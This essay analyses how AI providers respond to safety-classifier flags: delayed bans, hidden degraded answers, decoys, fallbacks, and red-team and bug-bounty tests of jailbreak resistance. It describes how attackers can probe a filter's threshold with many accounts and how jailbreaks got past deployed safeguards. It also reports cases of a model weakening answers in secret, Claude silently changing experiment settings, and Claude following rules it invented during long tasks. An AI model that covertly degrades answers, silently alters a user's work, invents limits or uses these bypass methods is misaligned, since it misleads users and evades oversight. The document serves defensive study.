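According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. The work on the criteria had begun several months before the letter, so the shooting did not prompt all of it. A provider that changes its criteria can review earlier bans if it still has the records, but the letter does not mention any such review.

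Victims and their families are suing OpenAI, and British Columbia is pursuing its own legal options. The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents in September 2026, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order. Much of what is publicly known about OpenAI's human review therefore comes from the company.

The case shows that a review queue can catch the right account, and reviewers can act on it, without removing the danger. A ban takes away access to the model, which may not prevent harm that would come from the person rather than from the model's answers.

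This case cannot show that the old threshold was wrong. People know about the account because of what its owner did later, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the similar accounts the company banned in 2025 belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were 10,000, a rule that referred them all would have sent the police to 10,000 people who were not going to attack anyone, some of them teenagers or people in a mental health crisis. If there were 20, the same rule would look obviously right. The case also doesn't show what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack.

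In another case a referral did lead to an arrest. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today story, describes a 25-year-old in Florida who began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up in March and went on to threaten to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages, which an officer judged to be repeated rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. The police found that he had also been harassing the woman directly and arrested him that month. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges in August and received eight years' probation. He had named a target and a deadline, so even the old criteria should have caught him.

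*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline. To judge the figure, readers would need to know how many accounts the reviewers considered, how many they banned without a referral, and how many referrals the police found credible. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, could supply some of these numbers.

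Referrals over violence are rare compared with reports of child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports of such material to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The law requires those reports, and a reviewer only has to decide what an image shows. With a frightening conversation, the reviewer has to predict whether the person will attack, so the threshold for referral matters much more.

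OpenAI has since added milder steps before a ban. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence, and that it might pause an account if this happened several times. A pause gives reviewers time to read the conversations, though a person in distress may feel shut out.

### Holding posts and delaying bans on other platforms

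Social networks and game companies have used human review and delayed penalties for much longer than AI providers have. On Facebook, the people who run a group can require that they approve each post before it appears. *Post Approvals in Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied this setting with data from more than 200,000 groups. After groups turned on post approval, members posted less, but they commented more on the posts that appeared and reported fewer of them. The people running the groups did not spend significantly more time there on average, though groups with post approval tended to appoint more people to run them.

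This is encouraging for human review, but the conditions were unusually good. A group's leaders know its subject and many of its members, and a post can usually wait until the evening. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a failing program usually can't wait, and the reviewer doesn't know them and may know nothing about the field. Holding every flagged answer for human review makes most sense when there are few flags and the work is already slow, as in a research programme with a few dozen verified laboratories.

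Online games offer the closest parallel to delayed enforcement. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, often bans cheaters some time after detecting them, and other companies ban in waves. In a 2014 Reddit post, Valve's head, Gabe Newell, wrote that one check for a group of paid cheats led to bans for 570 players but worked for only 13 days before the cheats' makers found a way around it, which he called fairly typical. He added that Valve seldom discusses its methods because doing so helps cheaters attack them. If a company bans each player as soon as a check succeeds, the cheat's seller quickly learns which update exposed it. The seller learns much less from a later ban of hundreds of players at once, which also catches more of the customers.

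Honest players pay for this in the meantime, because they keep losing to people whom the company already knows to be cheating.

### What delay hides and what it lets through

The same reasoning applies to someone probing an AI provider's filter. Suppose the provider answers every request normally and closes an account one week after its first flag. An attacker who tests one position at a time on the earlier line of 1,000 positions then waits a week for each result, so the ten-step search takes ten weeks instead of an afternoon.

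An attacker with several accounts can test several positions at once. Nine accounts, at positions 100, 200 and so on up to 900, divide the line into ten pieces, and the account closures a week later show which piece contains the boundary. The attacker can then find its exact position in two more rounds.

| Accounts testing at once | Rounds needed | Time with a one-week delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 weeks |
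| 9 | 3 | 3 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 2 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 1 week |

Delay therefore slows attackers with few accounts much more than attackers with many. The provider can make the search harder by varying the wait. If closures come anywhere between one and four weeks after a flag, the attacker can't assume an open account has escaped closure until four weeks have passed, and the nine-account search takes up to 12 weeks. Using many accounts also leaves traces in stored records, such as related prompts from accounts opened on the same day.

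Waiting also lets the provider judge a whole operation and remove it all at once. Between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted over 40 networks that broke its rules, including scams and covert influence campaigns, according to Nimmo (2025). Closing one account in such a network at its first flag would have warned the people running the others.

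The price is everything the model answers before the provider acts:

harm from waiting = harmful answers per day × days of delay × harm per answer

Delaying enforcement does little damage where harm builds up slowly over many answers. A competitor who wants a million examples to train a rival model, and collects 10,000 a day, has only 7% of them after a week. A spam campaign loses much of its value if it has to keep replacing accounts, and mail filters stop some of its messages anyway. Fraud is a harder case because each day of waiting may cost individual victims money they never get back. A provider might wait long enough to identify the whole fraud network, but not to collect further evidence about how it works.

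If the first answer gives someone a working attack on a hospital's computers, or the missing step in making a pathogen, it may do all the harm. Closing the account a day or a week later doesn't take the knowledge back. The formula doesn't fit such cases because it assumes that every harmful answer adds the same amount of harm. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough for it to detect them before anyone used them at scale. That is a reasonable goal for cybercrime that depends on repetition, but it helps little where a single success is enough. In those subjects the provider has to block the answer first, even though the block gives the attacker feedback, and then search the stored records for the same person's other attempts.

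## Hidden responses: the June 2026 reversal and experiments with decoys

Delayed enforcement hides a flag from the user for days or weeks, while a hidden response may hide it permanently. Anthropic built a hidden response into Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, disclosed its existence in a technical document, and abandoned it within two days. The company then explained why it had chosen secrecy and later changed its mind, so outsiders can check its reasoning.

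### Two days in June

Fable 5 came out on Tuesday, June 9. Its system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests, ran to 319 pages, and page 13 described a safeguard against people using Fable to develop frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording. The safeguard covered work such as building the software that trains a large model across many machines, or designing chips for machine learning. Users would get no notice, and no other model would take over. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by methods such as these:

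- prompt modification, which changes the text that the model reads
- steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activations, as ALTSTEER does
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights that a provider can switch on for chosen requests

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The 0.03% is an average over all customers. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their answers.

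According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), the company feared speeding up other developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models. A classifier would also stop the developers most willing to ignore those terms.

AI researchers objected at once. Understanding AI reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, called the policy "appalling", and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Late on Wednesday, Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong tradeoff, as Willison reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity did. Willison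 welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting this kind of work altogether.

Anthropic says that before the launch, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase the signs of distress. The prototypes show that a method meant to weaken one skill can disrupt a model's reasoning more widely, and a user who gets no notice would take the result for an ordinary mistake.

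### Anthropic's argument for secrecy

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz's essay on the system card, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust. Making it robust takes time and, until the classifiers improve, means flagging more harmless requests. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives.

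A visible switch does help people probe the classifier, because it reveals each flag. Mowshowitz quotes a Fable user who describes avoiding the word "improve" and asking for less of a bad property instead of more of the opposite good one. He suspects this was mostly a joke, but a rival could try the same thing.

However, hiding the flag protects least against developers of frontier models, the people this safeguard was aimed at. They can run the code that Fable writes, time it and compare it with another model's. They could also learn from the system card what to look for. The theory of noisy feedback suggests that someone who recognises a weakened answer 95% of the time needs hardly more queries than someone who sees a block. Secrecy should work better for advice that takes weeks to test, such as how to design a very large model.

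Anthropic also accepted the risk of probing in biology and cybersecurity, where it made the safeguards visible from the start. Secrecy therefore let Anthropic release Fable before a robust classifier for AI development was ready. It could instead have launched later or used a wider filter.

Anthropic warned that visibility would bring more false positives while it improved the classifiers, but did not say how many. The increase seems to have been mostly temporary, since by September Anthropic listed frontier AI development among the three categories in which false positives were rarest. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, notes that harmless machine-learning work can still trigger the filter, as Anthropic's documentation warns.

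The claim of "very few false positives" is harder to assess. The 0.03% covers all requests the safeguard would affect, or 300 in a million. Suppose 100 of the million came from developers whom Anthropic had good reason to stop, and the classifier caught them all. The other 200 flags would be mistakes, so two-thirds of the weakened answers would have gone to the wrong people. That is far fewer than the 5,000 false positives in the example at the start, but the people affected would not know that their answers had been weakened.

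Secrecy also makes such mistakes harder for the provider to find, because users can't report a flag they don't know about. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it asked users to report wrong flags through a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button or an appeal form.

### The case for the restriction

Anthropic had better arguments for the restriction than for hiding it. Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for a company to keep competitors from using its best model to build their own, whether its motive is safety, business or both. Anthropic clarified that its main targets were foreign adversaries. Terms of service do little to deter them, and delayed enforcement would not have done much either, because they can replace a banned account.

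Mowshowitz also thinks the hidden version was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged only by the answers people received. It would have affected few people, and they would still have got a helpful answer. He points out that every AI company already inhibits some outputs in ways users can't see, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent content.

This last comparison overlooks that testers can measure a limit that comes from training and publish the result, because the limit applies to everyone. But a hidden response depends on the request, so testers whose questions don't trigger it will report performance that customers who do trigger it don't get.

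Anthropic used a training limit for Fable 5.2 in November. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the launch announcement, which says that the company held back some skills during training, including the optimisation of low-level code for AI chips. In those areas Fable 5.2 performs about as well as Opus 5.5. The announcement also says that Anthropic does not alter these skills while the model is serving users, and that requests on a few related topics visibly fall back to Opus 5. Because the training limit is the same for everyone, no user can be wrongly singled out, but no one can be exempted either. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, so the limit applies even to vetted customers.

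### What a wrongly flagged researcher loses

Suppose a university researcher wants to compare two ways of training a language model and asks Fable to write the code for each. The classifier flags only the second request, and the researcher isn't told that the resulting code has been weakened. A poor setting in that code makes the second method lose the comparison, and the researcher publishes a paper advising against it. With a visible fallback, the researcher would know that Opus had written the code for the second method and could repeat the comparison using one model for both.

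Understanding AI reports that critics feared this kind of damage to academic research, including tests of Fable itself. A tester who unknowingly measured the weakened version would publish a misleading score. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mentions another complaint, that people were paying for a model that didn't do what they expected.

A user who sees a fallback can appeal or take the work to another company's model, and usually loses at most the difference in quality between two good models. With a hidden response, the user loses more as they build more work on the bad answer.

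In his Interconnects essay *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepts that Anthropic has the right to use visible filters, even annoying ones. But he calls a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned", since it misleads the person it is supposed to help. He asks why Anthropic had visible classifiers for other subjects but not for AI research, and suspects that the difference had more to do with protecting the company's lead than with safety. After the reversal, he praised Anthropic's speed but wrote that the change did not fully restore trust.

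Hidden responses also harm people whose requests were never flagged. Mowshowitz would rather have a visible filter that triggers on 0.3% of requests than a hidden one that triggers on 0.03% and leaves people worrying about 3%. These percentages are guesses, but they allow a rough comparison. In a million requests, the visible filter interrupts 3,000, while the hidden one weakens 300 answers and leaves people doubting 30,000. If a weakened answer does as much harm as a visible interruption, the hidden filter is worse overall when the average doubt does more than 9% as much harm as an interruption. Having to check an answer against a second model could easily do that much harm.

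### Suspicion after the reversal

Social networks have faced the same difficulty with shadow banning, in which a platform hides someone's posts without telling them. The practice is meant for spammers, who may keep posting to nobody instead of opening a new account. But a spammer who suspects a shadow ban can check for the post from a second account in a minute. An ordinary user is less likely to think of this and can't easily tell a hidden penalty from a post that nobody liked. Once users know that a platform uses shadow bans, they can read any drop in attention as a punishment.

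Claude's users showed a similar suspicion in November 2026, after the reversal. On November 24, the startup founder Pietro Schirano posted that Claude tried to sabotage AI research "at every stage". The post drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse compared two image models trained on his own work. He had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, and had built the other with Google's Gemini Neon and trained it for 4,000. He also said removing Claude's changes from another project made it run 1.6 times faster.

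Edwin Wee Arbus, a member of Anthropic's communications team, said that Claude made mistakes but denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports. According to KIberblick, Arbus also admitted that the hidden safeguard in June had been a mistake, and said that screenshots of the outdated system card had contributed to the new accusations. He thought many of the reports described overcaution, in which Claude keeps following rules it has made up during a long task. He asked users to send details of affected sessions so that Anthropic could investigate.

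Breunig considers the accusations unsubstantiated because he had seen only screenshots and anecdotes, not full records or repeatable experiments. In his own machine-learning work, Claude silently changed several settings between experiments. GPT and GLM models caused similar problems, as did models with their guardrails removed. He attributes these problems to training that rewards models for acting on their own initiative. Some users treated Claude's apologies as confessions, but Breunig notes that a model will usually apologise when accused, even if its work was good.

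The suspicion had some basis, since Anthropic had hidden a safeguard before and had openly limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills. KIberblick points out that Anthropic can't rule out the training limit affecting work users consider ordinary machine learning.

Still, a bad answer is weak evidence of a hidden response, for the same reason that a flag is weak evidence of danger. Suppose that 5% of a model's answers are bad for ordinary reasons, and that a hidden safeguard spoils another 0.03%. The safeguard then causes only about 0.6% of the bad answers. If it instead spoils 30% of an organisation's answers, it causes about 90% of the bad ones. The organisations that Anthropic targeted would therefore have had good reason to suspect a safeguard, but most other users who suspected one would have been seeing ordinary mistakes.

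A fair test would give Claude the same programming task many times, described in half the requests as work on a frontier language model and in the other half as work on something unrelated, such as a weather model. Judges would score the code without knowing which description was used. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70% would take about 300 runs with each description. The test would show whether the topic of a request affects Claude's performance, but it would not detect a skill that training had weakened regardless of topic.

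### Decoys that look like success

Fable's hidden safeguard weakened answers that were still meant to help. A decoy goes further, imitating what the attacker wanted but containing nothing useful. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested decoys with a system called ProAct in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*.

ProAct was tested against automated attack programs. Such a program sends a prompt, uses a language model to judge whether the reply is harmful enough, and rewrites the prompt if it isn't. After a refusal, the program keeps trying. ProAct is designed to make it stop early by returning replies that the language model wrongly judges harmful enough.

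ProAct first uses a language model to detect when the protected model has refused a request. A second model then writes a harmless answer that looks dangerous, working from a short summary of the request so that it is less likely to produce anything harmful by accident. Many decoys look like concealed instructions but are meaningless text in a code such as Base64, which turns data into strings of letters and digits. A third model judges whether the decoy appears to contain detailed, harmful information. If it doesn't, the third model explains why and the second model tries again.

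Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models, with four attack programs and four collections of harmful requests. These results are for HarmBench, one of those collections. Two of the attack programs are TAP, which rewrites single prompts, and X-Teaming, which holds whole conversations.

| Protected model | TAP: success without and with ProAct | X-Teaming: success without and with ProAct |
|---|---|---|
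| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% → 2% | 100% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67% → 12% | 99% → 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% → 0% | 86% → 33% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78% → 0% | 100% → 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% → 0% | 77% → 13% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1% → 0% | 54% → 29% |

Across all the attacks and collections, the average fall ranged from 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, which was already fairly resistant, to 61 for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest single fall was from 94% to zero. But X-Teaming often still succeeded, because ProAct only acts when the protected model refuses. If the model answers a harmful request, the attacker gets the real answer.

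A safety classifier can supply the missing trigger for a decoy. When the researchers combined ProAct with a filter that reads the model's answers, X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-4.1-mini fell to between 0% and 2%, compared with 8% to 26% with the filter alone. A filter alone has to catch every dangerous attempt in a long series, but a decoy needs only one refusal or flag before the attack succeeds, provided the attack program then stops. The combination was much less effective against another attack program, DAGR, which still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time.

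These programs were easier to fool than a careful attacker would be, because they had no information about the decoys and no way to test what they received. The researchers also used GPT-4.1-mini both to judge replies for the attackers and to check the decoys for ProAct, which could have made the deception easier. That advantage may have been small, since ProAct worked about equally well when they replaced its judge with a weaker or stronger model, but all the judges came from OpenAI.

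The evidence on ordinary users is weaker still. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. But the protected model rarely has reason to refuse those instructions, so the test hardly ever activates ProAct and can't show what happens when the model wrongly refuses a harmless request. In that case, instead of an open refusal, a toxicologist might get a page of nonsense that another model has revised to look real.

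### When deception raises an attacker's costs

An attacker who knows about decoys can keep going after the first apparent success and test each answer. Decoys then still have some value, because testing takes time. If one apparent success in ten is real, the attacker has to test ten on average to find it. With some illustrative testing times, the costs look like this:

| What the attacker receives | How they test it | Time per test | Average time to find a real answer |
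|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | Decode it | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Attack code | Run it on a spare computer | 10 minutes | Under 2 hours |
| A design for a large AI model | Train a small version | 3 days | 30 days |
| A laboratory procedure | Carry it out | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |

Attackers with enough equipment can run several tests at once, and an expert can throw out the least plausible answers without testing them. The table therefore overstates the delay for a well-funded group. It is most realistic for a novice working alone on something that takes a long time to test.

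A decoy that is hard for an attacker to check is also hard for an honest user to check. A virologist who received a false procedure could lose the same two weeks, waste expensive materials and perhaps have an accident. In the worked example, where the classifier flags 5,000 harmless requests and 95 harmful ones, a provider that answered every flag with a decoy would deceive about 53 honest people for each attacker. Telling the public about the decoys would warn some honest users, but it would also give them reason to doubt every answer about virology.

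A provider could avoid most of this harm by sending decoys only when it had much stronger evidence than a single flag. For example, stored records might show that an account had sent 300 slight variations of the same jailbreak prompt, and a reviewer might confirm that it was an attack. ProAct's trigger, a refusal, is far too broad. Even with good evidence, decoys make sense only if the attacker can't quickly test what they receive. A decoy would barely delay someone who can run attack code in ten minutes, and a visible block or fallback would protect almost as well without deceiving anyone.

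## Adversarial tests: what it took to get past deployed safeguards

Zhao and colleagues tested their decoys only against automated programs in a laboratory. Anthropic has also had professional testers, bug bounty participants and other AI models attack the safeguards on a product it sells. It expected those safeguards to hold for several days against top experts, but not to be unbreakable. It worried most about universal jailbreaks, because an attacker with a narrower one has to start again for each new task.

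### The tests of Fable 5

For most of the tests, Anthropic wrote cyberattack tasks, including making ransomware and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one of the simpler tasks |
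| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Automated tester | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | One attack on the Firefox browser and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
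| 10a Labs, a testing company | Mostly the same | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |

Bounty participants spent over 1,000 hours attacking Opus 4.8, which was behind the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. Anthropic's launch announcement cites those hours as evidence for Fable 5. Attempts averaged 36 seconds, which suggests that most were quick tries. Unlike real attackers, the participants could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

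The private bounty did target Fable. If its 2,000 failed submissions were like random trials, they would rule out a success rate above about one in 670 with 95% confidence. An attacker who automated 100,000 similar attempts might still succeed as many as 150 times.

UK AISI made the most progress against Fable itself. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably complete a long one. They were still working on it when Fable launched.

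The same institute had found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious query that OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and Digital Today reports that finding it took about six hours. UK AISI warned against comparing this time with the one for Fable, a comparison that would make Fable look much stronger. For the Fable test, the institute had to adapt its methods to long tasks and had little time to do so.

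Long attacks are harder to get past a classifier because each step is another chance for a flag. If every step had an independent 10% chance of triggering one, the classifier would flag about 96% of 30-step attacks before they finished. This protection disappears when a single answer is enough to cause harm, so good results against long cyberattacks are weak evidence that a classifier will catch questions about biological weapons.

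### What the automated tester measured

The automated tester was a version of Opus 4.7 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it would not refuse to attack. It could restart or go back to an earlier point whenever a classifier blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, and 5% against Fable 5. Most tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak succeed on more realistic ones.

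This tester lost only a turn when blocked, but a real attacker might lose an account. Published research finds that an automated search can get past a classifier using only yes-or-no feedback. The search produces very many flagged requests, so defenders watch for patterns across requests.

The 5% figure also comes from a system that stops when a classifier raises a flag. Most people use the product with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on, and in that setup the tester could probably have completed over half of the tasks, as it did with Opus alone.

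Anthropic's cyber capability evaluation, which ran in blocking mode without the fallback, has a similar limitation. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. A hard block would end the work there, but with a fallback, Opus 4.8 would continue from those earlier turns. Anthropic concluded from how consistently the classifiers fired that Fable gives an attacker no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does, but this doesn't account for any progress Fable had made before the flag.

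### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch because of a jailbreak report. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the company believed that what they accessed threatened national security. At least five other companies also called.

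Accounts of the next day differ. An official said the government spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos and no details of the threat. That evening the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

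Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

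Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report. She said the researchers had asked the questions ordinary defenders would ask.

A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying the company dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. The criticism has some force even if the finding was harmless. Officials could not easily tell that Friday whether the bypass was narrow or the first sign of a universal one, and Anthropic, which assured them it was narrow, had a commercial interest in the model.

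Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and visibly sends those requests to Opus 4.8. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

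The 99% figure applies to only one known technique. Anthropic did not publish how many more routine coding requests the new classifier flags. If the new classifier flagged just one more request in every 1,000, a million coding requests would produce 1,000 extra fallbacks to stop a technique that gave attackers nothing they didn't already have.

### How a wide margin changes the value of a bypass

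A bypass helps an attacker only to the extent that it provides something they couldn't get elsewhere. In the Amazon case, the bypass provided almost nothing extra, in large part because of Fable's wide safety margin.

On the earlier line of 1,000 positions, answers become dangerous at 700. Suppose a minor jailbreak gets requests through up to 50 positions past the point where flagging starts. If the classifier flags everything from 680, the jailbreak reaches 730 and the attacker gets some dangerous answers. If it flags everything from 600, the same jailbreak reaches only 650, where answers are still harmless, but the classifier also flags honest users' requests between 600 and 680.

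The fallback further lowers the value of getting past the classifier. If the original classifier had caught the Amazon requests, Fable would have passed them to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus's own safeguards had stopped it, the requests could have received much the same answer.

A wide margin also creates a political problem. The classifier is set to block many harmless requests, so there are more ways to bypass it, and each bypass looks like a broken safeguard to anyone who doesn't know which requests are dangerous. By September, Anthropic had decided that Fable 5.1 would let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, so at least part of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass for in June may now be permitted.

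### A scale for severity

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic's draft adds up scores on four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
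- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about the technique?

A zero on the first question ends the scoring at CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the total, for example if one output is dangerous enough by itself, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

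By that rule, Amazon's finding would presumably also be CJS-0, however easy it was to reproduce. The company that lost the dispute drafted the rule afterward, so others have reason to examine it closely. It is still a sensible rule for deciding how urgently to respond, because fixing a bypass that gives attackers nothing new can harm honest users more than the bypass did. The baseline is its weak point, since if every provider's safeguards had the same serious gap, each company could point to the others' models and score its own gap at zero.

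### Results for newer models

Anthropic has since used the scale to report that it knows of no critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out one rated high.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests without producing a working attack using Fable alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows individually. Four of those ten led to a working attack, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well unaided, but it does not report testing this. It also does not name the weaker model, so the result does not show how Fable's own fallback would have performed.

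10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker built by Gray Swan, the company that ran the bug bounties, got useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

Anthropic also reran its own automated test, with some changes to the tasks, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5, even though the newer classifier flagged much less defensive coding. This suggests that a better classifier can flag honest users less often without making attacks easier.

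The results for Fable 5.1 do not automatically apply to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The first stage of the cyber safeguards reads a particular model's activations, so Anthropic has to retrain it for each new model and testers have to attack it again.

OpenAI's main published figure for GPT-6 Astra is its refusal rate on a fixed set of cyber jailbreak tests, which OpenAI reports as 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacker models wrote the prompts with instructions to beat earlier GPT models, which partly explains Sol's low score. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra is less likely to have just learned to recognise them.

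Even with a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight attempts if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success. OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers account for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget. Astra also improved on earlier models by this measure. But OpenAI ran all these tests on the model alone, with the production classifiers off, so they show how often Astra might help an attacker whom the classifiers miss, not how to respond to a flag.

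### The missing comparison

Attackers as a group have far more time than testers. A thousand people who each spent an hour trying to break Fable would match the time spent on the whole public bounty in a day. Companies also choose which tests to commission and which results to publish. Anthropic published UK AISI's progress against Fable even though it was unflattering, but it also published an excellent result from an unnamed partner, so outsiders can't ask that partner what it tried.

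The largest gap in the evidence is whether a fallback, a partial answer or a delayed ban helps attackers more than a hard block does. More tests of the same kind would not fill it, because they compare models, or old safeguards with new ones, instead of keeping the classifier the same and changing only what happens after a flag.

To find out, a provider could randomly assign paid testers to groups that face the same model and classifier, with the same threshold:

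| What happens after a flag | What the group would measure |
|---|---|
| Hard block | The baseline |
| Visible fallback | How much the weaker model's answers, and the work done before the flag, help an attacker |
| Partial answer | Whether the permitted details add up |
| Normal answer, with the account closed a week later | How much attackers get before the closure, and how much the wait slows their search |

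A fifth group would use only the fallback model, to provide the comparison with Opus alone suggested earlier.

The tasks should be ones that the strong model can complete and the fallback model can't. Anthropic's robustness tasks would be a poor choice because weaker models can usually complete them, so a fallback would look dangerous even where it gave attackers nothing new. A better candidate is Anthropic's existing test of exploiting since-patched flaws in an old version of Firefox. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

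The provider would count completed tasks, partial progress, requests, flags and accounts used. If nobody got past the classifier, all the groups facing it might score close to zero, so the provider might have to loosen the threshold equally for all of them. The number suggested earlier for detecting a doubling in effort was 50 testers per group. If each tester spent 20 hours, the five groups would need 5,000 hours, about five times as many as the public bounty took. Automated testers could do a first round far more cheaply and show which comparisons are worth repeating with human testers.

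A parallel trial would give security professionals authorised work under the same conditions and measure how much they finished. If the fallback let professionals finish most of their work and attackers got no further than they would with Opus alone, the provider would have good reason to prefer it to a hard block for that kind of task. If attackers got much further, the provider could keep the fallback but start it in a fresh conversation, without the stronger model's unfinished work, and run the comparison again.
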